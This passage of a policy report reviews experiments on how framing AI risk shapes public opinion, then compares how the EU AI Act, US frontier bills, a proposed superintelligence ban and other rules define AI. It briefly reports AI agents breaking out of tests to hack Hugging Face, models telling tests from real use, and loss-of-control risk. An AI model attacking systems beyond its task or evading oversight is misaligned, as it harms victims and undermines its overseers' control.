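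Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. A dash means the article gives no result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
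| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows would be negative. Five of the six are positive, although only the +0.18 remains statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The one negative figure, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the same correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that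 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Ratings are an imperfect measure of distraction, because a person can rate every problem as serious. For a 2019 report from GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had 2,000 Americans rate the importance of thirteen problems, from surveillance to failures of critical AI systems. The averages all fell within 0.15 points of one another. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, which require people to choose between problems, in their first two studies, but their main analysis uses the ratings.

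*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but still treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

### From points on a scale to people

A rise of 0.25 points on a five-point scale means that the ratings of 100 people who read headlines about existential risk add up to 25 points more than those of 100 similar people who read no headlines. If everyone whose rating changed went up by exactly one point, the headlines changed the answers of 25 people in 100.

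Far fewer would go from doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe to believing it. A five-point scale has four gaps between neighbouring answers, and someone who moves up one point crosses only one of them. Suppose that the answers roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points (a figure chosen for illustration), and draw a line at the control group's average. Half of the control group is above the line. Among those who read the headlines, the share is

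Φ(0.25 / 1.2) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. So about eight people in 100 cross the line.

Both figures are net changes. If some readers lowered their ratings in reaction to the headlines, more than 25 must have raised theirs. Kestin and Soares could see both increases and decreases because they asked the same people twice.

The conversion also helps with null results, meaning those that aren't statistically significant. In Study 3, the rating for the impact of immediate harms rose by 0.11 points (p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40. At the bottom of that range, a net 18 readers in 100 would have lowered their rating by one point out of ten. The result makes a large distraction effect from reading five headlines unlikely, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

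### Nearer and later dates

In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon tested whether people ignore AI because it seems far off, and would want more from government if told it will arrive soon. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes the experiment, which divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was the control. Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same.

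UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the later date more believable. The result could also be due to chance, since they tested several outcomes in several groups.

Prior beliefs may explain part of the null result. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a survey of Americans, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was two years away. People who already expect it that soon learn little from a text that gives the date as 2026. But they should find a date of 2060 reassuring, and the 2060 group worried more, so either people aren't confident in their forecasts or something else explains the result.

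The group sizes also limit the conclusion. If each group had about 610 people, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be 5 to 6 percentage points for a yes-or-no question on which opinion was evenly split. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed a shift of three or four points. They also compared dates within the future-system framing, without a text about AI's present effects on jobs. All their policy questions concerned work or research funding, so their result is weak evidence about support for a pause or for safety tests.

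Zhang and Dafoe found something similar in their 2019 report. They asked whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, and randomly specified a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The answers did not differ detectably.

### Terms, tone and content

In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe gave each person one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten technologies used it. The term affected the answers for nine of them, including Google Search and industrial robots. On average, people who saw "automation" picked about one more technology than those who saw "AI", and people who saw "robotics" picked about half a technology fewer.

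In a separate test, however, Americans' agreement with a statement about the need for careful management did not detectably depend on whether it referred to AI, robots or both. About 82% agreed, which left little room for a change in wording to increase support. Different terms brought different machines to mind, but there was no sign in this test that they changed what people wanted done about those machines.

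One result comes closer to comparing the two framings. The respondents supported developing AI more than they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Average support for high-level machine intelligence was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, equivalent to 24 people in 100 answering one point lower. The same people answered both questions, so the comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that support depends partly on which system people have in mind.

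Critics of AI coverage often object to language that makes software sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' views in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of excerpts that described either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain terms. For example, the human-like version says nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". The final sample was 815 people who passed a reading test and answered questions before and after reading the excerpts.

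When Hou and colleagues pooled the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of four in favour of no effect means the data are four times as likely if the wording had no effect as they are under the alternative hypothesis. Such evidence is more informative than an ordinary failure to find an effect, though a small effect could still exist, or build up over years of reading.

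A fifth group, the "Doomsday" condition, read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks. Its 97 members came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and became less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change, which measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change, was 147,324. With 97 people, that implies an average shift of somewhat more than half a standard deviation, which is large for one sitting.

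But Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, even though the study had four other randomly assigned groups. This is a particular problem for the result on safety testing, because the questions on that topic differed before and after the reading. The result on AI's effect on society is firmer because that question stayed the same. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed belief that people might lose control of AI, which is the belief closest to the future-system framing.

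All these readings were short. Outside experiments, people hear about AI for years, from sources they have chosen, and they also hear opposing views. A single session could understate the effect of repetition, or overstate the effect of a message that people will soon hear contradicted. Field's short readings had no significant effect on AI experts either, although that experiment was much smaller. At the Harvard talk, nine of the 15 people with little prior knowledge of the subject raised their estimates, compared with none of the ten self-described experts. A text may therefore have most influence on people who are new to the subject. Fewer people are new to it now than when Hoes and Gilardi's participants read their headlines in early 2024, before any AI agent had broken out of a test to attack a real company.

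### Making a distant risk personal

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows people how a possible future event would affect them, rather than when it might happen. Participants answered questions about their lives, then spent several minutes working with a language model to write a story in which a policy failure affected them personally. In one story, cuts to training grants led to a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. In another, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life.

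The researchers compared these writers with people who read a ready-made story and with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The effects are measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
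| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Under the same bell-curve assumption, an effect of 0.54 would raise support from 50 people in 100 to about 71, while 0.16 would raise it to 56. The stories made both risks feel closer, but had a large effect on policy attitudes only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because that topic is less polarising. They measured attitudes with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second, which may explain some of the difference.

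Neither topic was AI risk. A loss-of-control scenario is unfamiliar, like a satellite attack, and the effects in the science-funding experiment were larger among people who knew little about the issue. But a satellite attack is easier to picture, and few people deny that one could happen. The experiments show that a personal story can change policy attitudes where a date did not, but they don't show that it would do so for superintelligence.

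Campaigners are also looking for messages that feel close to people's own lives. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for action on AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changes a reader's mind, so a low-ranked message could still be persuasive.

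Trippenbach and colleagues propose talking about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This nearly reverses the distraction argument, since attention to present harms would help prevent future ones. Their test doesn't show whether this strategy would work, because a voter who wants protection for children might be satisfied with a law on chatbots.

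### An advocacy group's poll

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Between 59% and 78% favoured federal oversight in eight differently worded questions, according to its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute presents this as proof that support holds up when the wording changes, but the questions also described different policies. Support was lowest for national-security testing and highest for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. The range therefore reflects both the wording and real differences in what people want.

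The poll's highest figures came from agree-or-disagree statements. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. This is weak evidence of support for an actual law, because the statement didn't specify how the switch would work or what it would cost, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given.

More useful are the questions that offered the same ban against different alternatives.

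| Proposed ban | Alternative | Chose the ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% |

The drop from 57% to 38% can occur without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes regulated data centres best and unregulated ones least will choose a ban when the alternative is unregulated data centres and reject it when the alternative is regulated ones. The same applies to the much larger drop for powerful AI. A campaigner could truthfully report either 63% or 21% support for a ban, but neither figure means much without the alternative that respondents were offered. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* also found 63% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI, and that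 figure calls for the same caution.

### From opinion to legislation

Even strong public support may have little effect if voters care more about other issues. In a Seismic survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 commentary, notes that AI was not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important, although in January it was rising faster than any other. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests largely decide the outcome. If so, a message that moved AI from thirtieth place to fifth could affect legislation without changing anyone's opinion about what the law should be. Most of these experiments would miss this effect because they asked people what they thought of AI, not how much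 it mattered to them compared with other issues.

In a late 2021 experiment, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some messages contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others contained expert information. A control message gave only basic facts about the think tank. The researchers then recorded which legislators clicked on the material and which signed up for or attended a webinar.

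*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 legislators responded to the basic message, about 13 would respond to either of the others. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party, and that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage.

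Reaching legislators directly is a considerable advantage in public opinion research. But a click doesn't show how a legislator would vote, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT was released. The experiment also compared economic and geopolitical themes with social and ethical ones, so it can't show whether a warning about superintelligence would have drawn more legislators to the webinar or fewer.

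## How laws define the AI they cover

Legislators who vote for a bill commit themselves to its definition of the systems it covers. Some definitions fit only machines that nobody has built, while others fit products on sale, so a legal text is fairly good evidence of which framing its drafters used. The duties it imposes are usually better evidence than its vocabulary, because drafters copy wording from one another. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier law, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, reappears almost word for word in a federal bill, so the two texts are not independent judgements about what to fear.

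*Concepts in advanced AI governance* borrows a checklist for legal definitions from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. Under this checklist, a definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. These aims conflict. For example, a count of training operations is precise but only loosely related to danger, while a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" is closely related to danger but imprecise.

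### Generality in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act became law in 2024. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition includes no comparison with people and doesn't require a model to act on its own. The Act's separate definition of an AI system does mention autonomy, but it allows for "varying levels of autonomy" and so excludes very few systems on that ground.

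A company can't easily check whether its model has significant generality, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with an indicative test. A model meets the test if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test treats the ability to generate content as evidence of generality because, according to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that precede the rules), large generative models produce content so flexibly that they suit many different tasks.

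Another recital suggests that a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general enough. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A billion-parameter model would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, a very large amount of text for such a small model. Larger models reach the threshold with much less text.

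Inferring that a model is general because it can generate content works well for language, since people can put almost any mental task into words, but less well for pictures. An image generator can make posters, product designs and fake photographs, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably call these a family of related tasks. The guidelines exclude some models trained with more computation, such as one that only transcribes speech or only predicts the weather. The test is only indicative, so a company can still argue that its image model does too few things to count as general.

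The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Autonomy matters in the Act only at this second stage, where the criteria for designation include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

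These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone most duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment but not change the definition of a general-purpose model. The delay affected the older part of the law, which is also closest to the current-system framing.

### Compute and company size in American frontier bills

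In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It defines frontier models in two steps, neither of which refers to autonomy. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.

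The bill addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight", or evading the control of its developer or user. The drafters thus applied the concerns of the future-system framing to a category of existing products. The single-incident rule excludes the gradual, compounding damage that Kasirzadeh describes and most harm from chatbots.

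Duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending. A licensed outside organisation would also judge whether such a developer's precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could be quite permissive for the most ambitious systems, because someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases could accept a considerable chance of disaster.

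The sponsors present the size tiers as a way to spare small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and shows no action after its referral to two House committees on 23 July.

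S. 2938, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but would give the government much more access. According to the summary on Congress Docket, developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for oversight, including nationalisation. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September 2025.

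Hawley's bill also defines artificial superintelligence, with an unusually demanding standard for autonomy. The system must be able to operate on its own for long periods, exceed human cognitive performance across domains, and potentially modify itself to get round human control. The department is meant to look out for such systems, but a company's duty to cooperate depends on the compute threshold, not on this definition. The bill therefore sets rules for systems that companies can already build, while its definition of superintelligence anticipates a future one.

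The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as an incident that developers must be ready to identify and respond to, but doesn't define it. S. 2938 defines it as AI behaving contrary to human instructions or oversight, or subverting them. That definition clearly covers the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but read literally, it also covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500.

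California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, resembles the FRONTIER Act in most respects. Its definition of an AI model refers to a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and, like the European wording, sets no minimum. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A law's wording may therefore reflect what companies would tolerate as much as how legislators pictured AI.

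### AGI in the defence budget

Congress legislated on AGI by name in the annual defence act that became law in December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The provision requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials, who must write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The committee must also analyse what could lead to AGI, study adversaries' pursuit of it and consider how commanders could override AI.

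This is the plainest form of the future-system framing, a statutory duty to plan for AGI before it arrives. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. According to the text on Bill Sponsor, S. 2604, a similar standalone bill, defined AGI as having the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

Leaving the term undefined does little harm here, because the duties fall on officials who can choose their own working definition, and no company has to guess whether it is breaking the law. The committee's lack of resources is a greater weakness. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the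 committee existed, though the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. Although the provision is strong evidence that AGI has entered legislative language, it does little to show that AGI has become a priority.

A neighbouring provision, section 1533, requires an assessment of the "major" AI systems that the Pentagon already uses. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. As Basumallik and colleagues note, some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. The number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a cyberweapon operated by a handful of people could do, though it is a reasonable guide to how widely a faulty office assistant could mislead people.

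### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence. Their initial summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also counted if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

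This wording makes superintelligence slightly easier to reach than AGI as S. 2604 defines it, because a broad range of tasks can be fewer than most tasks. It also drops the usual meaning of superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the model probably also met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence.

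The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced three weeks later sets a higher threshold, so a system that only matches human performance no longer qualifies. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds".

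Whether either version covers models already on sale depends on three things that the reported wording leaves open. The first is which humans to use for comparison. A model that beats the median adult at writing a contract may still do worse than a good lawyer, which is why Morris and colleagues specified percentiles of skilled adults. The second is what counts as one domain. By the ten broad abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used, GPT-5 fell far short of matching people in most domains, but a prosecutor who listed a thousand kinds of written office work would get a much higher share. The third is how to treat modification, since developers can turn a chat model into an agent by adding software around it.

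The announced version probably covers the best models of December 2026. They match or beat skilled people in mathematics, programming and many kinds of professional writing, and a court could easily call that a broad range. The version in the bill probably doesn't cover these models, unless the court compares them with an average person and counts only work done at a computer.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or get round restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that existing models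 could automate research and hack in this way. By their account, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying some of today's models, whether or not these are superintelligent.

Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Laws on explosives do the same, so the objection would apply to them too. According to MIRI, a ban also has to apply before superintelligence arrives, so it needs a margin that will inevitably include some systems that are not superintelligent.

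The better objection is that the bill is unclear. Reckless and intentional violations could both bring up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. "Deceive humans" is a particularly bad test without further conditions, since even a small chatbot can write a convincing lie. Someone who downloads an open model might possess a banned system without knowing it.

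Casar said that the bill, now S. 5493, would not pause all AI. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many. After the pause, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

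### Rules about use

Most laws on chatbots and deepfakes apply regardless of a system's generality or autonomy. California's law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must make clear that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Minors get extra protection, including regular reminders to take a break. The law could cover a model built with a tiny fraction of the computation used for GPT-6, but would not cover a system with superhuman mathematical ability that could not meet a user's social needs.

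Deepfake laws often don't define AI. Minnesota's law on election deepfakes covers a realistic recording or image of something a person never said or did, if its production depended substantially on technical means rather than on an impersonator. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill, passed by the US Senate in January 2026, that would let victims of sexual forgeries sue people who knowingly make or share them. Both the law and the bill place the duty on the person who misuses the tool.

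California's legislature adopted its frontier and chatbot laws, one closer to each framing, in a single 2025 session, and the governor signed them about two weeks apart. In Illinois, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as introduced, would cover both subjects by requiring both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. Legislators evidently don't have to choose between the two subjects, though neither example proves that one never displaces the other.

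Congress might instead divide the subjects between the federal government and the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that later led to the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI but not those on using or deploying it. The federal government would have regulated the most advanced models, while the states kept authority over chatbots and deepfakes. An agent that attacked a company during a test would have fallen under federal authority as part of development, though the victim might reasonably consider it use.

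China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They set no threshold for generality or autonomy, and they exempt research that doesn't reach the public. Providers are responsible for the content and must try to prevent discrimination. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. These duties reflect the state's concern with information and social order. The current-system framing can therefore support political control as well as consumer protection.

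Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and deals directly with autonomy. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access to data, give it a traceable identity, and decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. It treats autonomy as a setting an organisation chooses, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to MIRI's. The framework also warns that people who approve an agent's work may come to trust it too readily.

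### Three systems under the same laws

The table shows whether three hypothetical systems would fall under the definitions if the bills became law. The first is a small image generator that a start-up trains with 5 × 10²² operations. The second is a coding agent that was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and can work alone for a day, sold by a company that has $20 billion in revenue and spends even more. The third is a superintelligence that the same company trained with 10²⁷ operations and that exceeds people at almost every cognitive task.

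| Definition | Image generator | Frontier agent | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Probably not, as it is below 10²³ | Yes | Yes, once on the market |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes, once on the market |
| Section 1535 | No | Partly, as the committee also plans for general-purpose AI | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, with the strictest duties | Yes, with the strictest duties |
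| S. 2938, duties | No | Yes | Yes |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | No | Probably not | Yes, if it can also act alone and potentially modify itself |
| Ban, superintelligence | No | Probably not as introduced | Yes |
| Ban, precursor characteristics | Probably not, though its pictures can deceive people | Yes, by the sponsors' account | Almost certainly |
| California, companion chatbots | No | Only if it can serve as a companion | Only if it can serve as a companion |
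| Minnesota, election deepfakes | If someone uses it for one | If someone uses it for one | If someone uses it for one |
| China, generative services | If open to the public | If open to the public | If open to the public |
| Singapore, agents | No | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, if an organisation runs it as an agent |

Only the laws about use and the Chinese measures are likely to cover the image generator, although it could seriously harm someone whose face appears in its pictures. The compute thresholds treat the frontier agent and the superintelligence almost identically, because a threshold has no upper category unless legislators write one. Only the ban attaches heavier consequences to superintelligence as such.

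A superintelligence might also never go on sale. The EU's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before placing them on the market, and the Chinese measures have a similar gap. S. 2938 would still require a developer to hand over material for testing, but its prohibition applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring developers' plans to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. The proposed ban covers all internal use. Covering internal use matters most to the future-system framing, since the first system capable of escaping control might do so in a laboratory. The 2026 incidents began in tests, which makes that risk seem much more plausible.

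### How a legal proxy drifts

Legislators usually use the number of training operations as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as the ability to design a weapon. Maas calls it "governance misspecification" when a proxy no longer matches the law's purpose. For example, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send a warhead through space on a path that was not strictly an orbit.

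The American export controls on computers failed more gradually. Officials revised the threshold six times within a decade, or about once every 20 months. Computing power was doubling at roughly the same pace, so each threshold was obsolete by about the time officials replaced it. If speed doubles every two years, ordinary machines become 32 times faster in a decade, and a threshold that once singled out rare and powerful computers will by then include common ones. Maas notes that the controls may even have harmed national security by holding back American manufacturers.

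AI compute thresholds can drift in two directions. As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ with models that are no longer exceptional, as happened with the computers. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. If the computation needed for some dangerous capability is *C* today and falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

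*C*/*r*^*t*.

If *C* is 10²⁶ and *r* is 3, the requirement falls to 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years and to 10²⁴ in about 4.2. A small laboratory could then train a model with the capability that worried the drafters while staying well below their threshold.

Raising the threshold solves the first problem but worsens the second, and the FRONTIER Act only lets officials raise it. The bill requires them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but they couldn't lower the threshold if those gains made smaller models dangerous. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an agency can clarify a statutory definition but generally can't override it, so a new definition would need another act of Congress. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department propose a different definition for Congress to approve, which is slower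 but could lower the threshold as well as raise it. The EU's approach is better still, since the Commission can amend the threshold and can also designate individual models below it.

### Compute, capability, use and size as triggers

Despite its drift, compute is a useful measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. This is the clearest advance notice available, and it gives an authority time to prepare. But compute doesn't measure the autonomy that developers add after training through tools and permissions. A compute threshold is best for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and is too crude for deciding which ones to ban.

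A definition based on capability is much closer to what legislators care about. A rule about helping people make pathogens would apply equally to a giant general model and a small specialised one, however they were trained. The weakness is that someone has to test for the capability, usually once the model exists, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, described models with dangerous abilities and added a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as an interim technical test. It also included models that someone could easily modify to show such abilities, and the sponsors of the ban later used almost the same wording.

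Laws triggered by how AI is used are the most durable because they don't depend on the technology. A law against sexual forgeries will make sense however future image generators work. Another strength of use-based laws is that they put responsibility on the person who chose to cause the harm. They are weakest when AI is highly autonomous, because there may be no such person. Nobody knowingly told OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face, so a rule against "knowingly" misusing AI would not have covered that case.

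Developer size is the least direct of the four. It limits the cost of regulation to companies that can afford it, and for now those companies build most of the leading models. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, so a company can't escape by splitting itself up. But its larger tiers require both high spending and high revenue. A laboratory that spent $15 billion building a superintelligence and sold nothing in the meantime would not qualify even as "large". Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced roughly that kind of plan, with no product before superintelligence. Requiring either high spending or high revenue would close the gap, but it would also cover companies with high revenue and modest AI budgets.

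## How framings appear in the priorities of institutions

Governments and companies also set priorities without passing laws, by choosing what an expert body will study, what a summit will discuss and which limits a company will accept voluntarily. Three recent cases show whether a change of framing goes with a change of agenda, budget or remit. They cannot prove that the framing caused the change, because an institution may adopt new words after deciding to do different work, or an outside event, such as an election or a break-in by AI agents, may change both the words and the work.

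### The narrower International AI Safety Report

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright alongside the dangers of advanced systems. The second edition, published in February 2026, left out those first four subjects. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

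Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for focusing on the frontier. Uncertainty is greatest there, which makes a rigorous assessment especially useful, and other bodies can cover the rest, in particular the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They also cite the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which led to the report. The declaration stressed misuse, control and cybersecurity at the frontier, but it also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it could have justified either a frontier focus or a broader scope.

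The dates don't show how much the UN panel affected the second report's scope. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, a month after the report's planning phase ended. But governments had agreed in September 2024 to create such a panel, so the planners could have expected it. The panel may have prompted them to narrow the scope, or they may have already wanted to drop some subjects, which the panel could then cover.

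Bengio and colleagues note that some of these "emerging" risks are already causing documented harm. Loss of control takes up eight of the 52 pages in the chapter on risks. More than half the chapter covers scams and fake intimate images, manipulation, unreliable systems, and effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. People who study generative models in use would recognise most of these concerns.

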